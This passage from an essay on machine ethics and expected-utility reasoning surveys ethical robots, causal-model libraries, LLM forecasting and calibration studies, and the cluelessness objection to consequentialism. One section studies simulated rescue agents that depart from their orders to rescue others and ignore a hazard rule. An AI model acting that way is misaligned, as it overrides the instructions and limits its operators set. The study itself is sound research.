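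Anderson and colleagues concluded that machines could follow Bentham's theory at least as well as people, given the same data. They still gave it up, because they thought it conflicted with the intuitions of expert ethicists: it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five. They wanted a theory to agree with those intuitions as well as to be consistent, complete and practical. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which a stronger duty can override.

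Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty takes priority when duties conflict, so the team built MedEthEx, a program that learns one from examples. It handles only dilemmas in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The user scores each option on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. From four cases that ethicists had already settled, the program derived a principle that covered the rest of the 18 possible cases. The program does not add up the scores, because the team thought fixed weights could not express how the duties interact.

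A utilitarian would not accept MedEthEx as an improvement on JEREMY, which could give answers its users disliked. MedEthEx reproduces the judgements of ethicists, and Anderson and colleagues say it can learn only where ethicists agree.

### A robot that simulates its next move

JEREMY's users had to predict the consequences themselves. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that predicted them itself, using what the paper calls a consequence engine. Every half second, a simulator simulated about 30 possible next moves over the following ten seconds and rated the danger of each to the robot and to any human nearby.

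In the example used to explain the idea, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. Danger is rated from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a low-speed collision is rated 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the human |
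| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous for the human. Here that action is moving ahead right, so the robot bumps into the human to keep her out of the hole.

This rule puts the human first and neither adds utilities nor weighs probabilities. Adding the two danger scores would give the same answer here, since ahead right totals 8 and the other actions total 10 or 20. But if the collision would do the robot 7 units of harm, ahead right would total 11, and an evaluator who added the scores would let the human fall. The rule would still select the collision. Probabilities could also change the answer. If the human had only a 30% chance of walking into the hole, her expected danger if the robot stood still would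 be 3, less than the 4 from a certain collision.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports that the physical robot ranked actions by a weighted sum of how close they brought it to its goal and to the "humans", and the danger to each party. The designers chose weights that made human safety dominate. They also programmed the world model in advance, so the robot could not respond to changes in its surroundings.

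In the tests, small wheeled robots played the humans and a marked area of floor was the hole. With one "human", the robot intercepted it in every run. When two headed for the hole, the robot saved one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. A blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) explains that in the failures, the robot started towards one, switched to the other, and ran out of time to save either. The team had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should write one.

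Switching back and forth between actions is a problem for expected-utility calculations too. When two actions score almost the same and the program recalculates every half second, small errors can reverse the verdict each time, and neither score includes the drawbacks of changing course. *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) attributes the robot's dithering to its having no memory of its earlier choices, but judges that always sticking to the first choice would be just as bad.

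Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine for a simulated five-by-five grid so that they could check every possible run. They proved that if the robot believed a human was in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human never fell into the hole. They could not prove that no human ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. The proof covers how the engine selects actions and takes its predictions as given. Winfield wrote in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025) that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use.

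### HERA and its causal models

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library for testing one situation against several ethical principles. Its users write a causal model of the situation, which lists the possible actions, their consequences, and the causal links among them. According to *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), HERA's core is a program that checks whether logical formulae hold in such a model, and each ethical principle is a set of formulae. A utilitarian principle in HERA adds up the utilities of each action's consequences and permits an action only if no alternative has a higher total.

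*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes Juno, a later re-implementation. In Juno, an action causes a consequence if both occur in the model and the consequence disappears when the action is removed. Juno's developers used this to program the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad results. Two of its conditions are that nothing bad may be the means to something good and that the utilities of all the consequences must add up to more than zero.

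Because of that last condition, the doctrine's answer depends on where the manager puts the zero, which is arbitrary and would not affect a ranking. On the manager's scale, releasing the water has a total of −20, so the doctrine forbids it. If the manager instead counts the town's escape from a flood as a gain of 200, the total is 180 and release meets the condition.

These models also fix the background facts. Releasing scores −20 whether the model contains a severe storm or a mild one, while holding scores −240 in a severe storm and 0 in a mild one. The manager gets two opposite verdicts and has no step for combining them with the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) also raises the concern that a person must build the causal model and the machine cannot revise it when it gets new information. HERA's achievement is to let people apply rival principles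 to the same facts, so they know that any difference in the verdicts comes from the principles.

### Hypothetical retrospection

In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) built a system that handles probabilities. It was partly a response to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that expected utility requires a single number for every outcome. A holiday in Hawaii is worth more than an apple, for example, but it is hard to say how many times more, and 1,001 apples are hardly more tempting than 1,000.

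Hansson's alternative is to imagine looking back from each way a choice might turn out and ask whether the choice was still defensible. The program counts an outcome against an action if another action could have led to a better outcome and had at least as high an expected utility. It then adds up the probabilities of each action's remaining outcomes and picks the action with the highest total.

In the example, an automated university library is deciding whether to recommend a book to a student who is revising the night before a test. The library's records show that all the other students borrowed the book, but recommending it would use their data without consent. If the library recommends it, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it and a 0.05 chance that the other students find out. The student's chance of passing is 0.7 if they use the book and 0.3 if they don't, so it is 0.6 × 0.7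 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 with a recommendation and 0.3 without one. If a pass is worth 1, the verdict depends on how bad it would be for the other students to find out.

| Utility of discovery | Recommend | Say nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Say nothing |

The program necessarily makes the same three choices. With utilities on one scale and no other principles, the action with the highest expected utility can always be defended, because no rival's is as high. Every rival has some outcome worse than one of the best action's outcomes, so it loses part of its total. Looking back explains the choice but never changes it.

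The procedure can depart from expected utility when the user adds rules or ranks utilities in classes. Kolker and colleagues added a rule against misusing data to the first case. Every outcome of recommending then fails the test, while saying nothing keeps the 0.3 probability that the student passes anyway, so the library says nothing. They also let users place some utilities in a higher class, any amount of which outranks everything below it. This answers Hansson's worry about apples and holidays, but it has a serious drawback. If discovery is in the higher class, the library must stay silent even when the chance of discovery is one in a million. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that a higher class takes priority however improbable its outcomes are. The user must also supply every outcome, probability and utility.

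### Rescue robots that depart from orders

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compared utilitarian and rule-based designs on the same task. A simulated rescue vehicle has orders to save one particular victim, but may come across four others. It can carry two people at a time, and each victim has a deadline. Some areas are hazardous, and a rule forbids entering them. The utilitarian design makes a detour if picking up another victim would raise

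U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The formula contains no probabilities. Each design ran on the same 1,000 random maps, first with hazards that slowed the vehicle and then with hazards that did not. The table gives results for the second condition.

| Design | Makes detours for others | Obeys the hazard rule | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim saved |
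|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | Not needed | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Rule-based | No | Yes | Not needed | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian with rule | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful design makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time, and makes at most one per mission. It saved an average of 1.54 people per mission, compared with 1.36 for the design that combined utility with the hazard rule alone. When hazards slowed the vehicle, the dutiful design saved the most people of the five designs. Under those conditions, the rule-based design saved the assigned victim more often than the amoral one (81.3% versus 72.6%), because the direct route through the hazards took longer.

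The dutiful design saves more people than the utilitarian design, despite its extra restriction, because the utilitarian calculation stops too early. The utilitarian design maximises a utility made up mostly of lives, but it compares the present only with the moment just after it picks up the new victim. A five-move detour through safe ground gains 50 and loses 5, so the design takes it. If the delay means that the assigned victim dies ten moves later, the calculation leaves out that loss of 100. The dutiful design's extra check covers a longer period. These results are therefore a good argument against scoring outcomes too early rather than against utilitarianism.

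### Do language models choose this way?

A language model's choices may look as if it had a utility function, even though nobody wrote one for it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical cases from four areas, including heart disease and childhood fever. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then worked out which penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral would best explain the model's decisions.

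Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. At a 30% probability of illness, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 60%, the expected penalty for diagnosing falls to 0.4, so the model should diagnose. The table shows how often the models chose the option with the lowest expected penalty.

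| Model | Costs inferred from its decisions | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred after the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high thinking | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

The figures in the first column are somewhat inflated because the costs were inferred from the same decisions they were then tested against. Some models also deferred almost every time in some areas, which is easy to match with a low enough deferral cost. The second column is more informative and shows that the models described the costs behind their own decisions poorly. GPT-5 with minimal thinking did worse than picking randomly among the three options.

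Probabilities and utilities are separate inputs in the formula, but they were not separate in these models. When Yamin and colleagues put the true probability in the prompt, the implied costs also changed, and the models deferred less. When the predicted benefit was calculated as if only the probabilities had changed, its correlation with the actual benefit was −0.26. Allowing for the changed costs raised the correlation to 0.75. Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, but sometimes moved them too far or in the wrong direction.

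*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) uses a number, α, to measure how closely choices follow expected utility. At 0 the choices are random, and as α grows the best option is chosen more reliably. Helzner tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on insurance claims and on bets about urns, at five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. On the urn bets, GPT-4o's α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. For two options whose expected utilities differ by 0.02, these values correspond to choosing the better one about 90% and 74% of the time. GPT-4o's α declined similarly on insurance claims. The results for Claude were inconclusive on both tasks. Helzner warns against reading α as a general score for rationality, because it depends on the task and on the statistical model.

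A model could also make the same choices as a consequentialist without reasoning like one. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a wide range of models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. They used another model to sort the models' stated reasons into eight consequentialist types, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological types, which appeal to duties, rights or fairness.

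About 53% of the models' reasons were consequentialist when they reasoned before deciding, compared with about 62% when they decided first and explained afterwards. Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning before a decision as mostly deontological, but their overall average is close to an even split. Yet where the groups differed in size, models that reasoned first saved 79% of the extra lives at stake, compared with 64% for those that decided first. Models that appealed more often to everyone's equal worth, which the study counts as a deontological reason, also tended to save the larger group. The reasons were therefore a poor guide to whether a model's choices maximised lives saved. Since the dilemmas state who will die, they don't test how the models treat probabilities.

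### What the arithmetic adds

Once the inputs are given, the calculation is easy. The reservoir manager could reach the verdict by hand with a few multiplications. Anderson and colleagues expected an ideal program to do better than people because it would calculate strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. Strict calculation is an advantage, especially for a robot that has to compare 30 moves every half second. But a program is only as impartial as the weights someone gives it, and JEREMY evaluates only the actions its user types in.

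Speed is more useful for repeating the calculation with different inputs. In the library, the verdict changes when discovery is 4.8 times as bad as a pass is good. In the reservoir, it changes when the probability of overtopping falls below 1 in 12. Someone who knows the first figure can stop arguing about whether discovery is 10 or 20 times as bad, since both give the same verdict. A reservoir manager who knows the second can tell that a forecast of 0.1 has to be accurate to within about 0.017.

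## How well can outcomes and their probabilities be predicted?

To predict the consequences of an action, an evaluator has to list the possible outcomes, work out which of them the action would cause, and give each a probability. Most of the evidence concerns the probabilities, because they are the easiest part to test. Someone writes a question with a definite answer and a closing date, and forecasters state probabilities before the answer is known. The question writer has already listed the outcomes, so these tests cover only consequences that someone foresaw and could later check.

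### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and so on. Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. Suppose ten storms are coming, and the dam would overtop in exactly one of them if the manager held the water every time. Rosa says 10% before every storm. Tom says 50% before two of them, including the bad one, and 0% before the other eight. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Tom's forecasts are more useful because they partly separate the dangerous storm from the harmless ones.

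The Brier score measures this difference as the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Rosa scores (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.09. Tom scores (0.5² + 0.5²) / 10 = 0.05. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. With the manager's figures, Rosa's forecasts lead to ten releases and a loss of 200, while Tom's lead to two releases and a loss of 40.

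If the true probability of an event is *q* and the forecast is *f*, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The second term is the penalty for error. It is zero only when *f* equals *q*, so forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. The first term depends only on the event, so scores on different sets of questions are not comparable. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists older scores from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test: 0.096 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), 0.121 for the general public and 0.136 for the best language model of the time. Rosa's score is better than all three, even though she repeats one number, because floods are rare and her questions are easy.

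### How errors reach the verdict

The reservoir verdict changes at a probability of 1/12, or about 0.083, where the expected loss from holding the water (240*p*) equals the loss from releasing it (20). Estimates of 0.08 and 0.10 therefore give opposite verdicts, but few people could defend one over the other. Even with records of 900 similar storms, the standard error of the observed frequency would be about 0.01, half the gap between the two estimates.

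A mistake this close to the break-even probability of 1/12 loses little expected utility. If the true probability is 0.08, holding the water has an expected utility of −19.2 and releasing it has −20, so a manager who releases it loses only 0.8. When an error in the probability produces the wrong verdict, the expected loss is 240 times the difference between the true probability and 1/12.

| Estimate | True probability | Verdict | Brier penalty | Expected cost of the error |
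|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | Release | 0.0004 | 0.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.015 | Release | 0.0072 | 16.4 |
| 0.08 | 0.30 | Hold | 0.0484 | 52 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | Release | 0.0900 | 0 |

The largest forecasting error in the table doesn't change the decision, because both 0.90 and 0.60 are far above break-even. A good average Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster will help this manager, who needs someone who can distinguish a 2% chance of a storm from a 20% chance.

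### What a better forecast is worth

Suppose the manager had a forecast that is always right about whether the dam would overtop. There is a 0.1 chance that it predicts overtopping, in which case the manager releases the water and loses 20. Otherwise the manager holds the water and loses nothing. The expected score is 0.1 × (−20) = −2, compared with −20 without the forecast. The forecast therefore raises the expected score by 18, and no forecast of this event can raise it by more.

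Real forecasts are worth less than perfect ones. Suppose 10% of storms would overtop the dam, and a forecast raises an alarm before 80% of those storms and 20% of the others. The chance of an alarm is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. After an alarm, the probability of overtopping is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, and the manager should release water. Without an alarm it is 0.02/0.74, or about 0.027, and the manager should hold. Releases subtract 0.26 × 20 = 5.2 from the expected score and missed floods subtract 0.02 × 240 = 4.8, leaving −10. Always releasing would score −20, so the forecast is worth 10.

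Information that can't change the action is worth nothing in this calculation. If a second opinion would move the manager's estimate to either 0.09 or 0.15, the manager will release the water in both cases and gains nothing by paying for the opinion. A perfect forecast is worth most, about 18.3, when the initial estimate is at break-even. It is worth 10 when the estimate is 0.5 and only 2.2 when it is 0.01. So a manager with a close decision should try to learn more about the coming storm. Learning only that the long-run frequency is 0.08 instead of 0.10 would be worth 0.8.

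### People and AI systems in forecasting tournaments

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent geopolitical analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), this disagreement made Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock did much to establish forecasting tournaments, which judge forecasters by their scored predictions instead of their reputations.

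Superforecasters and experts in subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI were equally accurate overall in one forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts between June and October 2022, and scores them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The tie gives an evaluator no strong reason to prefer specialists for forecasts up to three years ahead, but it doesn't show that either group's forecasts were accurate enough to act on.

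AI systems have now caught up with skilled human forecasters on ordinary tournament questions. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers, forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of the top ten bots with the combined forecasts of the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table adds the latest season, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

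| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots' team score depends heavily on which bots are included. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer. The best individual people also keep a small lead. Professionals took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone separately.

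In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation of their old performance. The institute had listed the same caveat and planned a new human round for the autumn. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season. Those questions also hadn't resolved yet, so the bots couldn't have remembered the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* raises that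 possibility about earlier claims of parity based on questions that had already resolved.

Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that by August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than they would have by copying that price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that had beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. An evaluator whose question already has an active market can use the price. For other questions, AI has made good forecasts much easier to get. The alternative used to be hiring a team of superforecasters, which cost thousands of dollars and took weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), too long for decisions due within days.

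### Rare events and distant ones

Tournaments provide little evidence about forecasts of events as rare as a dam overtopping, because few such events happen during a tournament. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking 24 language models to forecast events in simulated worlds. They paused each simulation, gave each model a written report on the situation, and then replayed the rest 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster occurred in 15 of the 1,000 replays, its probability was about 0.015, and they could compare a forecast with that figure instead of with a single outcome.

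In a city simulator based on the game *SimCity*, Lee and colleagues asked models 940 questions about events with a probability of 5% or less. The events' true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. A reservoir manager who relied on such forecasts would often release water when the chance of overtopping was far below 1/12. If the true probability was 0.015, each release would carry an expected loss of 16.4.

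Some of this overestimation was unavoidable. The models had only a report, not the full state of the simulation, and Lee and colleagues selected these questions because the true probabilities were low. Someone with incomplete information should hedge, and their estimates will tend to be too high on questions chosen this way. The models also ran at low reasoning settings where possible. More capable models overestimated less.

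The models made the opposite mistake when forecasting quantities. In Freeciv, a strategy game, they estimated a level that each quantity had only a 25% chance of exceeding. When they forecast 150 turns ahead, the quantities exceeded that level 55.8% of the time. In the same test on historical records of measles in the United States, the figure was 82.3% at 20 weeks. If these errors carry over to reservoirs, a manager who consults the models may get too high a probability that the dam will overtop, but too low an estimate of how high the water will rise. Asking for both forecasts takes little effort, and a contradiction between them would be a useful warning.

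Errors also grow as the forecast horizon lengthens. In the city simulator, the excess error of forecasts of quantities rose from 0.028 at three simulated years to 0.050 at ten, on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true distribution. In Freeciv, the excess error more than doubled between 30 and 150 turns ahead. The yes-or-no forecasts in the city simulator did not get steadily worse, but the mix of questions changed with the horizon. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far on the real-world test skew towards the shortest horizons. Parity with superforecasters therefore applies mostly to near-term forecasts.

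### What would the action change?

Historical frequencies can be badly misleading about P(o | a), the probability of an outcome if the agent performs the action. Suppose records show floods after 5% of water releases and after 2% of decisions to hold the water. Managers may release water before the worst storms, which would make releasing it look more dangerous than it is.

In Alexander's political example, someone who wants to know whether a Democratic victory would harm the US economy asks how likely a bad economy is if the Democrats win. But a bad economy under a Republican president can cause a Democratic victory and then continue, so the answer could be "very likely" even if the Democrats do no harm. The remedy is to compare cases that are alike in other respects, such as releases and holds before equally severe storms. With ten yes-or-no background conditions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024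 combinations. No human forecaster would work through them all, but an AI system could. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no studies that show how well it works.

AI systems have been worse at conditional questions than at ordinary forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap in about late 2025, and that in November 2026 experts there still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at such questions. Freeciv tests by Lee and colleagues show one way models go wrong. After making a forecast, each model learned a true fact about what happened later in the game and could revise its answer. Where the fact made a noticeable difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move, and on average the revised forecasts were no more accurate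 than the originals.

A third simulation tested predictions of a policy's effects. Lee and colleagues gave models a report on an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people and asked how many more would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine. All 23 models compared did better than a baseline that left out the vaccine. With vaccination, the average excess error rose from 153 people at day 40 to 191 at day 60. Without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of equations for the spread of infection, using only the information in the report. When people understand a mechanism this well, an evaluator should use the equations, or at least give them to the model.

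Banks, unlike simulated patients, can look for loopholes. Card and Smith consider a legislator who regulates how banks decide on loans, and warn that the banks will pursue their own interests while obeying the letter of the law. To predict the law's effects, the legislator has to predict how the banks will respond, and past lending under the old rules may be a poor guide to that. A successful trial with a few banks would also be weaker evidence than it seems if banks behave differently once the rule binds all their competitors.

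### Language models' estimates of their own success

An AI agent that chooses which tasks to attempt needs to know how likely it is to succeed. In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could still predict better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve.

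The second experiment added money. Each model received nine offers of work, one after another, and could accept or decline each. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, so a model that maximised expected profit should accept whenever its chance of success was above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them on average. A model that accepted every offer would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of $0.50 per offer.

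The models received the result of each attempt before the next offer, but all of them remained overconfident. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose.

To check whether the decisions were rational, Barkan and colleagues grouped them by how much the model had earned so far and looked for a cut-off in its stated probability of success. In each group, a single cut-off predicted most decisions to accept or decline. Accepting and declining have equal expected utility at the cut-off, so it can be used to calculate the model's utility for money. For example, if a model with no earnings accepts a chance to gain or lose $1 when its stated probability is at least 60%, and $0 has utility 0 and $1 has utility 1, then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0, so losing $1 has utility −1.5. Every model's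 utility rose with money, and all were averse to risk. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated probabilities, and turned out badly because those probabilities were too high.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test is lenient because the cut-offs come from the same decisions they are meant to explain. The evidence of risk aversion is also ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more reluctant to accept work while its stated confidence fell only a little. A model that states a 70% chance of success and then declines the work may be risk-averse, or it may not be acting on the 70%. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever guides its decisions.

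In the third experiment, models worked on 499 longer software problems and estimated their chances of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the work progressed, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better. Any model's track record is a better guide than its stated confidence. If a model has succeeded at half the tasks to which it gave an 80% chance, its next 80% estimate should enter the calculation as 0.5.

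### Where predictions can support a verdict

Predictions are most useful for events that recur often, resolve soon and leave good records, such as changes in national economic output over the next quarter. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the Czech central bank's machine-learning model had an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists. Errors of that size are small enough for a decision that depends on whether growth will be 1% or 3%, but too large for one that depends on a tenth of a point. Epidemics can also be predicted usefully over a few weeks, provided that someone has measured how the disease spreads.

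Forecasters with a good general record can still be unreliable on particular subjects. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. A single surprise like this is weak evidence of bias, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated errors in the same direction are much stronger evidence, and an evaluator who knows about them should adjust the forecasts. Forecasts many years ahead deserve similar caution, as do predictions about new policies when the people affected can change their behaviour in response.

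How accurate a prediction has to be also depends on the decision. If the manager estimates the probability of overtopping at 0.02 and could be wrong by a factor of three, the true figure is at most 0.06, and holding the water is still right. If the estimate is 0.10 with the same margin of error, the true figure could be from 0.03 to 0.30, and the manager should look for a better forecast before opening the gates, if there is time.

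## Do consequences nobody can foresee undermine the verdict?

The reservoir calculation stops when the storm has passed. The effects of opening the gates go on for as long as there are people, and an evaluator who cares about everyone has to count them all. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that this makes consequentialism useless as a guide. He imagined a bandit in ancient southern Germany who, on a whim of compassion, spared a pregnant woman's life. It looks like a plainly good act until we learn that the woman was an ancestor of Hitler. His argument runs roughly as follows:

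1. We have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions will be.
2. If consequentialism is true, those effects largely determine what we ought to do, so we have no idea what we ought to do.
3. An adequate ethical theory must be able to guide action.

If all three claims are true, consequentialism is not an adequate ethical theory. Philosophers call it cluelessness when we have no adequate grounds for thinking that one action's total consequences are better than another's.

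### Why distant effects neither fade nor cancel

The first premise would matter little if distant effects were small. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart thought they were, and compared them to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that they grow. Helping an old lady across the road delays both her and the helper, so for the rest of the day each of them gets in other people's way at slightly different moments. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds will very probably change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child they have. Everything that child does is then partly an effect of helping the old lady, including the delays the child causes to other couples. Opening a dam has the same kind of effect if the water closes a riverside road for an hour.

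Good and bad effects need not cancel out, even when they are equally likely. Suppose an action has *n* later effects, each independently worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let S be their sum. Expanding S² gives *n* squares, each equal to 1, and the products of different effects, which are as likely to be −1 as +1 and so average zero. The average of S² is therefore *n*, and the typical size of S is about √*n*.

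| Later effects | Typical size of their sum | Share that fails to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Most of the effects do cancel, which is probably why the idea is attractive, but what remains can still be much larger than the manager's margin of 4 in favour of releasing water. With a million later effects, an advantage of 4 raises the probability that releasing turns out better from 50% to about 50.2%. If the effects depend on one another, as the crimes of a single dictator do, what remains can be even larger. Greaves accepts this version of Lenman's first premise: nobody is ever justified in being much more than 50% confident that one act will have better total consequences than another.

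### Is there anything to be ignorant of?

Lenman's worry seems to be about facts we can't discover, whereas Hájek doubts that the facts exist. If you help the old lady instead of going to the pub, comparing the two actions depends on what would have happened if you had gone to the pub. Hájek thinks that in a world that involves chance, there is often no truth about that. It would be silly to insist that the first coin tossed after your imaginary visit would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. Chance also affects who is conceived, and each generation brings more conceptions.

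Even if determinism is true, "if you had gone to the pub" may not pick out a single future. It leaves open whether you would have walked in 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second, and for all anyone knows one of these leads to a century of saints and the other to a century of tyrants. Specifying the millisecond would describe an action you can't choose, since nobody can time their steps that precisely. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness, and it would remain even if God told you which millisecond was best. Even an exact arrival time would leave the state of the rest of the world unspecified, and that also affects what happens next.

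Some philosophers hold that for any supposition there is one complete history that would have followed, even if nobody can know which. If so, Lenman's problem returns. Hájek takes their view seriously but finds it very hard to believe, and I see why a defender of Moore would want it to be true. Some claims about untaken actions also seem safe to make. After the storm, engineers who measured the inflow could establish that the dam would have overtopped, though not which children people would have had, which nobody could establish.

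An evaluator who uses probabilities does not need facts about which outcome would have followed. P(o | a) can be 0.5 even when there is no such fact. In one of Hájek's examples, a psychopath considers wiring a doomsday device to go off if a fair coin lands heads. It is not true that billions of people would die, so a theory restricted to what would happen cannot account for most of what is wrong with the plan. An expected-utility calculation multiplies those deaths by one half, which is enough to make the plan wrong. Hájek lists using probabilities, objective or subjective, as one possible way to save consequentialism. Another is to count only short-term consequences described in fairly general terms.

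### Equal and opposite stories

Greaves also uses expected utility to answer Lenman's second premise. There are countless stories in which releasing the water leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, and each has an equally plausible counterpart in which holding the water does. If the two stories have the same probability, they add the same expected loss to both actions. So although distant effects will almost certainly dominate what actually happens, the manager's margin in expected utility stays at 4 however many such pairs there are.

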